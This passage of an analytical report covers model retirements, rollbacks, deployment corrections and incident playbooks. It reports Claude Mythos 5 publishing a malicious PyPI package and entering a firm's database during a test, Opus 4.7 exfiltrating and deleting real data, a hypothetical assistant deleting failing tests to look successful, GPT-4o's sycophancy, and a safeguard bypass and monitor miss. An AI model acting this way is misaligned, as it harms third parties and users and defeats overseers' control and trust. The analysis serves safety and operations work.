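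For a large provider, testing may be a bigger part of the burden of keeping old models in service than chips, because engineers have to test each change to the prompt, filters or harness on every model still in use. OpenAI says it retires models so that it can concentrate on the ones most people use.

The flag that let users select a model also did not guarantee that ChatGPT would keep using that model. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o for its comfort could therefore lose it when they most wanted comfort.

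### Presets and notice

Style presets change a model's manner without replacing the model. Search Engine Journal reports that days after the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI said it was working on a default tone that would be warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o". That wording implies that no single tone suits everybody. GPT-5.1 followed in November with presets such as Friendly, Efficient and Quirky, and sliders for warmth, conciseness and emoji, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.1, aiming for ‘smarter, warmer’ conversations*.

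Personality presets are easy to offer because all users share the same weights, but for the same reason they work poorly as feature flags. A preset changes when the model does, so Friendly on one version may not sound like Friendly on the next. OpenAI cited these controls as a reason it could retire GPT-4o. The campaign to keep the model peaked about three months after the controls arrived, so they evidently didn't satisfy its most committed members, though they may have satisfied people who then stopped posting.

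Advance notice gives users time to adapt before the company permanently turns off the old model. It isn't a flag, because users can't set it. OpenAI's notice periods have varied widely.

| Model | Announced | Retired from ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first withdrawal | August 7, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | None |
| GPT-5 Instant and Thinking | November 2025 | February 13, 2026 | About three months |
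| GPT-4o, final retirement | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | May 28, 2026 | June 27, 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | May 28, 2026 | August 26, 2026 | 90 days |

The retirement that upset people most had the shortest notice of any OpenAI announced in advance, despite Altman's promise. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that GPT-5, which was retired on the same day, had three months' notice.

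The most useful arrangement lets users keep the old model until a set date. When GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May 2026, paying users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months. Administrators of enterprise and education accounts can switch on older models for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Free users, who are the great majority, have neither option.

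### Is continuity owed?

Lai argues that companies that deliberately cultivate companion-like personas should plan how users' relationships with them end, rather than treat a withdrawal as a purely technical swap. They could, for example, offer archives, optional access to the old model, or ways to carry parts of the relationship over to a new one. Wu adds that users bear the consequences of a decision the company makes. Large customers can protect themselves through contracts, but individuals rarely can. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, agrees that ChatGPT should be more careful with life advice, but points out that losing it without warning could hurt someone who already relies on it.

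Some users want continuity for reasons other than companionship, and from more than one company. *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum, makes the same complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro. One Reddit user, paraphrased in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), had relied on GPT-4o for sharp criticism of fiction and found that GPT-5 responded as if it had read a story it hadn't.

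Most of this evidence is users' testimony. It shows that they were distressed and that some described the model as a lifeline, but none of these studies measured users' health before and after the withdrawal. The best experimental support is indirect and comes from Kirk and colleagues, who found growing sadness among users of their warm variants.

The case against keeping GPT-4o is that each extra month of service exposed some people to its failures. Shortly before the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote in November 2025 that the model was insufficiently aligned and that he hoped it would die soon. He later deleted the post, which had offended the campaigners.

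Another objection is that the attachment may be a product of the fault. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT generations, cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, protests are no better as evidence than thumbs-ups. The paper interprets the campaign as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost ability, and its title rejects the common complaint that the successors had lost their empathy.

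This objection is strong for someone whose delusion GPT-4o had encouraged, but weak for a novelist who used it as an editor and wants it back. Wu's and Lai's figures suggest that the campaign included both kinds of user. Much depends on whether a company can keep the manner people like while removing the fault that hurts them. OpenAI tried to do this by switching sensitive conversations to another model, and about a fifth of the posts that made demands opposed this or similar interference with the model's behaviour. If warmth and uncritical agreement come from the same trained habit, switching models cannot fully separate them.

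The evidence supports a transition period better than a right to permanent service, and a more dangerous fault justifies a shorter transition. After restoring GPT-4o in August, OpenAI ran it for six more months without saying when it would end, then gave 15 days' notice. If OpenAI had announced the February end date in August, users would have had six months to prepare, and the flawed version would have run for the same length of time.

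## What a rollback leaves in place

OpenAI's model menu let subscribers switch back to GPT-4o. Returning to an old model changes later answers but doesn't undo what the newer version has already done. Software teams face the same problem when a release changes stored data.

Suppose the price service stores each price as text, such as "19.99 EUR". A new version splits the text into a number and a currency code, converts a million records and deletes the old text. An hour later engineers find a fault and reinstall the old code, but that code needs the deleted text, so the rollback turns a partial fault into a full outage.

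### Changing data and code separately

To avoid this, engineers separate the data change from the code change, as Hilton recommends. The full sequence has five steps:

1. Add the two new fields and keep the old text. The running version ignores the new fields.
2. Release code that writes both forms but still reads the text.
3. Convert the existing records.
4. Release code that reads the new fields but still writes both forms.
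5. When nobody expects to need the older code again, stop writing the text and delete it.

Through step 4 the team can go back one release, because each version has data it can read. Only the deletion is irreversible, and the team can put it off for weeks. The team has to store every price twice and needs several releases for one change. The method works only while the old form can hold everything the new one does. If the new version adds an expiry date to special offers, the old text format cannot store it, and a rollback makes every offer permanent.

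Readable data can still be wrong. If the new version halved every price it wrote, the old code will show the halved prices. Restoring last night's backup corrects them but loses today's orders. If each record carries the number of the version that wrote it, engineers can correct only the bad ones. Shoppers who bought at half price already have their goods, so the shop can only offset those sales, for example by asking for the difference. Engineers call this a compensating action.

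### What an agent has already done

An agent, a model that acts through tools, causes many effects of this kind. Its owner can cancel a purchase while the return period lasts and restore a deleted file from a backup. Merged code is easy to revert on the first day and hard to revert once other changes depend on it. Nobody can unsend an email. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, during a security test, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted some of its records. A backup can restore deleted records, but it can't make copied data secret again.

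Teams can postpone an agent's irreversible steps, just as they postpone deleting the old text. The agent can write a draft, move a file to a trash folder, or put code on a separate branch, and a person or a timer completes the step later. This slows the agent down, and a person who approves 200 drafts a day will probably stop reading them.

### The package that Claude Mythos 5 published

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes a case in which the effects spread to strangers. Anthropic had given Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment.

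The model found a document with instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI, the public Python package registry. It set out to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company's machines to install it. It needed an email address to register, and most email providers required a phone number. After failing to get money for a phone number, it found a free email provider that PyPI accepted.

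The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms, which install new packages in a sandbox to check them for malware. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the firm's live database.

Suppose Anthropic had shut the model down a minute after the package went online.

| Effect | Would the shutdown have prevented it? | Who could repair it |
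|---|---|---|
| The package stays available on PyPI | No | PyPI, by removing it |
| 15 systems run the code | No, because they fetch it themselves | Their owners, by checking or wiping the machines |
| One firm's credentials leak | No, because the code sends them automatically | The firm, by replacing the credentials |
| The model enters the firm's database | Yes | The firm, by checking what the model read or changed |
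| The model prepares another malicious package | Yes | No repair needed, because the session timed out first |

A shutdown prevents only what the model would have done next. Nobody was watching the session, and Anthropic identified the incident on July 24, long after the session had ended, then notified the affected organisations on July 27. Withdrawing Mythos 5 then would not have repaired any of the damage in the table. Anthropic kept the model in service, and its *Model deprecations* page lists it as active until at least June 2027. A canary would not have limited the damage either, because the model caused it during a test, with no users involved.

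Anthropic says that PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically. *The recent Anthropic security incident* (Hakan, 2026), a journalist's newsletter, identifies the package as "mlflow-ui" and links to a story in the newspaper Der Standard. According to the story's URL, someone from Vienna stopped the package. PyPI's systems and this person may both have played a part.

The incident involved two faults. Engineers can close an open network connection in minutes, but that doesn't remove the model's bias towards continuing, which is in the weights. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but by September it had concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned with this bias and had acted recklessly. When Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the session with stronger signs that the network was real, the model was not significantly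 less likely to go ahead. It gave up the upload only when a line in its input stated outright that the server was live on the public internet.

### Conversations, memories and training data

A conversation that began on the withdrawn version may continue on the restored one, which then reads everything the withdrawn version wrote. Anthropic's replays suggest how much that earlier text can matter. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when three turns of its own work followed the reminder.

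This case involved one model continuing its own work in one transcript, so the effect may be weaker when a different version takes over. Still, it is safer to start a new conversation after a rollback, or to truncate the old one before the faulty version's first answer.

Notes remain after a conversation ends. Keeper's skin-tone rule, for instance, passed to another agent a month later, and changing the model would not have removed it. A company can label each note with the version that wrote it and hide the suspect ones after a rollback, as with the halved prices. But this misses notes that a good version later bases on a suspect note. If a faulty version wrongly recorded that a user is allergic to penicillin, a later summary of the user's health by a good version will repeat the error and be labelled as that version's work.

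A model's text can also become training material. OpenAI trains its models partly on responses from existing models, so a faulty version's answers could help shape its successor. The company can remove those answers by version and date before training. If it has already trained on them, it has to repeat that stage of training without them.

Outside the company, text written by the withdrawn version may remain on websites, in other firms' code and in the training data of other models. This is usually a small problem for a version that lasted four days, since four days of output is about 1% of a year's. The exception is text that people copy because it is striking or useful, such as a code example with a hidden security hole.

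### Prompts and fine-tuned copies

Customers also adapt to a new version, and those changes remain after the provider rolls it back. For example, Google says the September 17, 2026 version of its Antigravity Agent, which works on files and runs commands, renamed the tool that creates files and replaced whole-file rewrites with edits to ranges of lines. Customers who ran the tools on their own machines had to rewrite that part of their software. To be able to return to the old version, they needed code that handled both sets of tool names, much as the price service wrote both forms of a price. Google shut down the old version 18 days later.

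Settings cause the same trouble. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's API no longer accepts the temperature setting for any model. A customer that returns to an older model and wants to restore its old temperature setting must also return to an older version of the API.

Prompts are easier to restore if the customer keeps each one with the model it was written for. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI was due to end a service that stored customers' prompts, and it told customers to move the text into their own code. Moving it is a nuisance, but it puts the prompt in the same version history as the rest of the program, so one rollback restores both.

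When a customer fine-tunes a model by training it further on the customer's own examples, the resulting copy inherits the original's faults. Repairing the original doesn't repair the copy, so the customer has to repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired version. On OpenAI's platform, even long-standing customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs after January 6, 2027, and existing copies shut down when their original models do.

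### Weights that anyone can download

A company can't roll back model weights it has published, because it has no access to the copies on other people's computers. Feature flags and safety filters don't help, because whoever runs the model can remove them.

The company can still reduce use of the faulty version by taking down its own download page, asking other sites to do the same, publishing a repaired version and persuading the makers of popular tools to use the repaired one by default. Its licence may also let it forbid further use, which affects businesses that worry about lawsuits. Firms that run the model for others can stop. For example, T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* page gives November 30, 2026 as the end date for GLM 5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and suggests GLM 5.3 as the replacement. Customers who prefer the old version can run it themselves.

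These measures work well when users want the repair. If a model writes broken JSON, most people will switch within weeks. If it gives good instructions for making a weapon, the people who keep the old copy will include those who want the instructions. The most effective measure is therefore to offer the model through the company's own servers for some months, where the company can still withdraw it, and release the weights only afterwards. Even then, the company learns only about harms that appear within those months and under its own filters.

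The same permanence is an advantage for a deployer. TecAdmin (2026), a site for system administrators, recommends open models partly because a model on your own server "never gets retired". A company that has kept a model's files can return to its last good version, whatever the developer decides.

### Is the old version still available?

Customers of closed models depend on the provider's schedule. The table combines dates from the providers with the Gemini 2.5 date from TecAdmin.

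| Model | Snapshot or release date | Service ends | Later requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | Fail |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 17, 2025 | December 1, 2026 | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | Fail |
| GPT-4o, last snapshot | November 20, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | Fail |
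| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 1, 2025 | January 22, 2027 | Fail |

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less, and may give as little as two weeks for previews. On October 14, it announced the end of the GPT-4o snapshots three months ahead, without explaining why the notice was shorter than six months.

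A customer can return to an old version only while the provider still offers it alongside the new one. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on September 2, and a customer who switched that day could return to 3.7 Flash for 36 days. If harms take 30 days on average to appear, as in the earlier example of the three-day canary, about 42% of the harms caused in those 36 days would have been visible by the end of that period.

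Schedules can also change quickly. On September 18, Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and that it would serve them "until further notice". Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reproduces a later notice that Google would send requests for 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash from December 1 and charge 3.8 Flash prices.

Forced rerouting keeps a customer's product running, which is better than an outage if the two models behave alike. But it also imposes an untested update on customers who pinned a version to avoid one. A customer who switches back to an old model name in an emergency may believe the rollback has worked while the new model is still handling requests. A failed request is more disruptive but much easier to notice. Google uses both approaches, and Google Cloud, its service for businesses, typically returns an error for a retired model.

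The same model can also stay available longer from one host than from another. T-Systems planned to stop offering Claude Fable 5 on November 30, 2026, although Anthropic will run it until at least June 2027. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate, so a customer who needs a retired version can check there too.

### Stored and served

Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. It says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, but that users then have to migrate, researchers lose models they were studying, and retirement carries risks for safety and for the models' welfare.

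Storing a model costs far less than running it. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, or two terabytes. At typical cloud prices, storing it costs about $40 a month. Running a single copy requires holding the weights in the memory of perhaps 16 chips, which at $3 an hour each cost about $35,000 a month, not counting extra capacity for busy hours or spares.

Engineers therefore can't simply switch back to a stored model. The provider can load it again, but may by then have replaced the chips and rewritten the serving code, and the current system prompt and harness will suit a newer model. Engineers would have to rebuild a working setup for the old model and test it, which takes days or longer. Customers can't load the files. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, an option for large companies that plan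 ahead.

### Older protections

An old version that is still running may be less safe than the one it replaces. Software has long had this problem, because going back to last year's operating system also brings back security holes its makers have since fixed. Some phones will not start an older system for this reason.

Part of the protection against harmful actions is in a model's weights, so a rollback can remove it. In a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. If Anthropic found a fault in Mythos 5.1 and went back to Mythos 5, it would also bring back the higher rate of harmful actions. Earlier models are not safe alternatives either, since an early version of Opus 4.6 and then Opus 4.7 also broke into real organisations during tests.

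A company can keep the newest safety filters when it restores older weights. Anthropic found that the cyber filters it ships with Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July. Another new safeguard, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, caught two but missed the PyPI case, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as a simulation. A filter that works on the newest model can fail on an older one that reasons differently, so engineers have to test the new filters with the older model before they need to roll back.

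## Rollback playbooks for a deployed model

A playbook is a document, written before anything goes wrong, that helps an engineer decide whether a fault in a model is real, which layer to change first and whether to wake anybody. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* estimates that engineers with a playbook repair a service about three times as fast as engineers who improvise, but it gives no data for the figure.

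A useful playbook covers six things:

- Triggers: the measurements or reports that start a response, with a threshold for each.
- Authority: who may act without asking anyone, and how far they may go.
- Order of actions: what to try first, how long to give it, and what to do if it fails.
- Messages: who informs customers, what they need to know, and when the next update will come.
- Rehearsal: how often the team practises, and how long each action took last time.
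- Review: who examines the incident afterwards, and how the findings change the playbook.

Google gives people separate jobs during an incident. An incident commander keeps track of the whole response, and a communications lead writes the updates. Only the operations team may change the system, to prevent conflicting repairs. Google's rule of thumb is to declare an incident if a second team has to help, if customers can see the fault, or if an hour of concentrated work hasn't solved it.

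That rule works only once someone accepts that there is a fault. During the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026, Anthropic could not at first distinguish users' reports from ordinary complaints, so the one-hour limit did not begin. A playbook for a model therefore also needs triggers for weak signals, such as a sustained rise in complaints within two weeks of a change to any layer.

Google's engineers practice handling outages by acting out past ones in a game called Wheel of Misfortune, and the company deliberately breaks real systems in planned disaster tests. A model team can rehearse a rollback with less risk by sending 1% of traffic to the old weights, with their old prompt and harness, and timing the switch. Google's incident reviews are blameless, which means they look for the conditions that led to a mistake and don't punish whoever made it, because engineers who fear punishment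 hide what happened.

### Deployment corrections

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, adapted this kind of planning to the most capable AI models after finding very little public work on what a developer should do when a model turns out to be dangerous after launch. They argue that tests before launch miss some dangers because users try things that testers never thought of. A model can also become more capable after launch, when people connect it to new tools or find better ways to prompt it.

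They sort the possible responses, which they call deployment corrections, into five groups. Most have since appeared in practice, though sometimes for commercial reasons.

| Group | Examples from the framework | A later case |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block some people, or keep access only for an approved list | Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations |
| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts, tool calls or users | Anthropic capped subscribers' use of Fable 5 in July 2026, apparently for lack of capacity |
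| Capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the context window, stop fine-tuning, train a dangerous skill away | Fable 5's filters hand risky requests to Opus 4.8 |
| Uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, cut off tools | Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its partners for defensive cybersecurity |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut the power, destroy the weights, wait for an independent review | OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April 2025, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 |

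Developers can combine these measures, for example by cutting off the general public while hospitals and power companies keep access. The framework covers only models that developers run on servers they control. O'Brien and colleagues also caution that training a model to refuse dangerous requests steers it away from using a dangerous skill but does not remove the skill.

The framework has four phases, which its authors took from cybersecurity:

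1. Preparation. The developer describes the threats, sets thresholds, assigns responsibilities and agrees on fallbacks with customers.
2. Monitoring and analysis. Staff watch the model's inputs and outputs, test it regularly, and sort real incidents from false alarms.
3. Execution. The team first contains the incident, for example by closing one user's account, and then repairs the cause, which may take much longer.
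4. Recovery and follow-up. The developer tests the repair, preferably with outsiders, decides whether to restore the model, compensates customers and reviews what went wrong.

The preparation phase includes fallbacks because suddenly withdrawing a model can hurt people. If an emergency service relies on a model, the framework recommends that the contract require a backup, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. It also recommends exceptions to availability guarantees in service contracts, so that companies aren't pressured to restore a dangerous model early.

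### Automatic and manual triggers

O'Brien and colleagues want software to act automatically where a person would be too slow. For example, closing a user's account doesn't take back instructions for making a pathogen that the user has already received. They also cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software. People still need a way to stop a model manually, because nobody can set an automatic threshold for a danger they haven't imagined. The main drawback of automation is that false alarms can take a good model away from its users. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest low thresholds for mild measures, such as filtering an output, and high ones for a shutdown.

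One of their invented cases shows how easily a threshold can go wrong. A model starts giving irrelevant answers to 15% of requests, and to 30% an hour later. Only about a tenth of those answers reach a person who can mark them as unsatisfactory; other software consumes the rest. An automatic limit shuts off most access once unsatisfactory answers exceed 3%. If the company calculates that share over all requests, the limit takes effect only when the fault reaches 30% and everyone who sees a bad answer complains. If it counts only answers that people see, the limit takes effect at the start if one in five affected users complains.

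In the same case, the night team shuts the model down at five in the morning while the chief executive is asleep, because the playbook allows it. The framework doesn't recommend a particular division of authority, but it offers as a model Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the production line can pull to stop the line. Amazon gave its customer service agents a similar power to withdraw a product after reports of defects.

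The paper predicts that companies will still hesitate to shut down a model, because a shutdown breaks customers' products, loses revenue, damages the company's reputation and may breach contracts. Less careful competitors can pick up the customers, and an openly downloadable model may soon offer the same abilities. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but few customers depended on either. As one remedy, the paper proposes that AI companies set up a fund to cover part of the loss when one of them has to withdraw a model, similar to the mutual insurance clubs in which shipowners pool large losses.

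### A playbook for an assistant that deletes tests

Suppose a company's coding assistant handles 50,000 sessions a day. The old version deletes a test file without being asked in 1 session out of 5,000, or about 10 a day. The new version does so in 1 out of 250, or 200 a day, because it has learned that deleting a failing test makes a task look finished. More sessions end with every test passing, so the new version scores better on the usual measure of success. A three-hour canary on 5% of traffic covers about 310 sessions and produces one such deletion, too few to show that the rate has risen. The company releases the new version to everyone.

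The harness logs these deletions and raises an alarm when it counts five in an hour. At the old rate of about 0.4 an hour, the alarm would go off by chance about once every year and a half, assuming even traffic. At the new rate of about 8.3 an hour, it goes off within the first full hour 92% of the time. Once the alarm goes off, the playbook prescribes four steps.

| Step | Owner | Time limit | Evidence that it worked |
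|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Turn off the flag that lets the assistant delete files without asking | The engineer on call, alone | 15 minutes | The log shows no unrequested deletions in the next hour |
| 2. Add a line to the system prompt that forbids deleting, emptying or skipping tests | The engineer in charge of the prompt | 2 hours | In replays of the affected sessions all tests survive, and scores on the usual coding tasks hold up |
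| 3. Send new sessions to the old version, with its old prompt and harness | The incident commander | 4 hours | The rate of lost, emptied and skipped tests returns to last week's |
| 4. Withdraw the assistant | The head of product, or the incident commander if there is no answer within 20 minutes | 30 minutes | No session can start, and customers have received a notice |

The flag comes first because it is quick, affects one behaviour and is easy to turn back on. It limits the damage to about 10 sessions, assuming the alarm takes an hour and the engineer uses the full 15 minutes. Without the flag, the fault would continue through the next two steps and reach about 60 sessions.

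The flag blocks deletion without changing the model's goal, so the model may instead empty the test file or mark the test to be skipped, and the log has to count those as well. The prompt line addresses the goal, but the team has only about ten affected sessions to check it on. If the team replays each one 30 times and no test disappears, the failure rate on those sessions is probably below 1%, by the rule of three, but this is little evidence about other sessions. A prompt line can also become less effective during a long session, as Anthropic's reminder to Mythos 5 did after three turns.

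Under Google's rule of rolling back first, engineers would restore the old version before trying the prompt line. The playbook puts the prompt line first because the flag has already stopped the deletions. Engineers have only two hours to try it, while others load the old version onto spare servers so that step 3 can start at once if the replays fail.

Full withdrawal is for cases in which the old version has the same fault, nobody can find the layer responsible, or the assistant has deleted files outside the user's project. Users with open sessions should get a few minutes to save their work.

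The company writes to the ten or so affected customers on the same day, with a list of the missing files and instructions for restoring them from version control. Any work not saved there is lost. For everybody else, it posts a status page notice with the version, the hours affected, what to check and the time of the next update.

Someone outside the team that released the version has to approve the repair before the version returns. The review should also add the deletion count to the canary's metrics and extend the canary. A full day on 5% of traffic would have produced about 10 unrequested deletions, compared with an expected 0.5 from the old version.

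### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The best-known full shutdown began with a government order. On Friday, June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to stop all access by foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

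The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's safeguards. When prompted this way, Fable 5 identified some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It argued that if such narrow findings were grounds for recalling a model, new releases would halt across the industry.

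Anthropic is an interested party, and the government has not published a technical case that outsiders could compare with these tests. The best argument for the order holds even if this bypass was minor. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. If researchers could get past a safeguard within three days, a cautious official might want the model offline until somebody understood how. But an export order is a poor tool for that, because even if Anthropic had been able to tell users apart, a ban on foreign nationals would have left American criminals with access.

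According to copies kept by the outage trackers Pulsetic (*Claude Status · History · Incident #4593*, 2026) and IsDown (2026), the company's status page announced the suspension at 00:50 UTC on June 13, about three and a half hours after the letter arrived.

Users could still choose any other Claude model. New sessions opened with the user's default model or Opus 4.8, while existing Fable 5 sessions ended with an error and developers' requests to the model failed, according to the Estonian site am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Notion had already built Fable 5 into its notes and documents software. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) shows that the company moved customers' custom agents to Opus 4.8 and closed its incident after 18 days and 19 hours. Lawyers advised other companies to search their systems for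 model names, aliases and routing rules that still pointed to the suspended models.

Nobody has published a total cost. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), relaying Forbes, reported that Anthropic offered partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between June 9 and 14, and noted that standard service agreements usually don't cover government-ordered suspensions. Investors complained that the freeze gave Chinese developers of open models time to catch up, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. O'Brien and colleagues had predicted this competitive loss, though here a government, not the developer, decided to withdraw the model. Britain's minister for AI and online safety said the pause had affected British customers and raised the question of technological sovereignty.

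The lack of a schedule also allowed rumours to spread. On June 22, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Remain Suspended Under US Export-Control Directive* (2026) corrected its earlier report that Fable 5 had returned on June 18 with nationality checks.

### How the model came back

Anthropic rolled forward by keeping the weights and training a new safety filter, which blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

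Access returned in stages, starting with trusted users. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he was satisfied with the safeguards for these "trusted partners". Miller (2026) reported for Fox Business, in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products worldwide on July 1, almost three weeks after a shutdown that had taken hours. The company promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible.

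Subscribers could then use it for up to half of their weekly allowance until July 7, a deadline Anthropic extended to July 12 after complaints, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). Counting the three days in June, subscribers had access for about the two weeks Anthropic had promised at launch, but under a tighter limit.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and to notify it quickly of serious bypasses. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass. The scale considers how much capability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily others could find the technique. Such a scale would give a playbook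 a trigger that developers and officials had agreed on in advance.

The Amazon finding shows how hard the scoring could be. Based on Anthropic's evidence, it would score low for added capability and breadth. But Anthropic also described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, which could score high for ease. The draft doesn't yet explain how to weigh the criteria against each other. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

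### What frameworks and laws require

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to explain publicly what they would do if a model's risks exceeded their own thresholds. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below those thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of that year went further, committing the company to withdraw a deployed model and replace it with a less capable one if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Companies write these promises themselves and can change them, which is why O'Brien and colleagues suggested penalties for breaking them.

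Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider comply with the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

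The Commission's procedure differs sharply from the Fable 5 order. The Commission may first open a dialogue in which the provider can offer binding commitments. It must state its grounds and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond, though it can move faster in urgent cases. This procedure would have met several of Anthropic's complaints. In its June statement, the company said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. But ten working days is a long time to leave a dangerous model online, so much depends on how readily the Commission treats a case as urgent.

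California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must report such incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers, before they began training a model, to be able to shut it down completely.

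The EU and California laws require developers to assess risks and report incidents, but neither sets a maximum time for withdrawing a model or requires developers to rehearse a withdrawal. The public therefore knows only the times that incidents have revealed. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o, while Anthropic announced the withdrawal of Fable 5 within three and a half hours. The two times aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic only had to stop serving a model while Opus 4.8 was already running for millions of people, and its time includes reading a legal order and deciding how to comply.

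Neither company's account of its incident includes a rollback time measured in a rehearsal. To be useful, such a time would need to be published with the name of the old version, the share of traffic its servers could take and the date of the test. It would go out of date quickly because spare capacity changes from month to month, and customers might treat it as a guarantee. Notion posted its notice about two and a quarter hours after Anthropic's. Companies that build on a model can at least measure their own part of the response by timing a switch to a second model during a quiet period.

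## Whether rollback protects against a misaligned model

A company that has timed its switch back to an older model knows how quickly it can withdraw a bad one. Some developers argue that because they can always roll back, they may release a model before anyone can be sure it is safe. This argument matters most for a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

Supporters of staged rollouts correctly note that people will use a model in more ways than any laboratory can test, so no developer can be certain before launch how it will behave. They argue that the developer can instead give the model to a few users, watch closely, and widen access only while nothing alarming happens. If the model turns out to be misaligned, the developer can return to the previous version, and only a few people will have been slightly harmed. On this view, no single release decision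 has to be right, because a later one can correct it.

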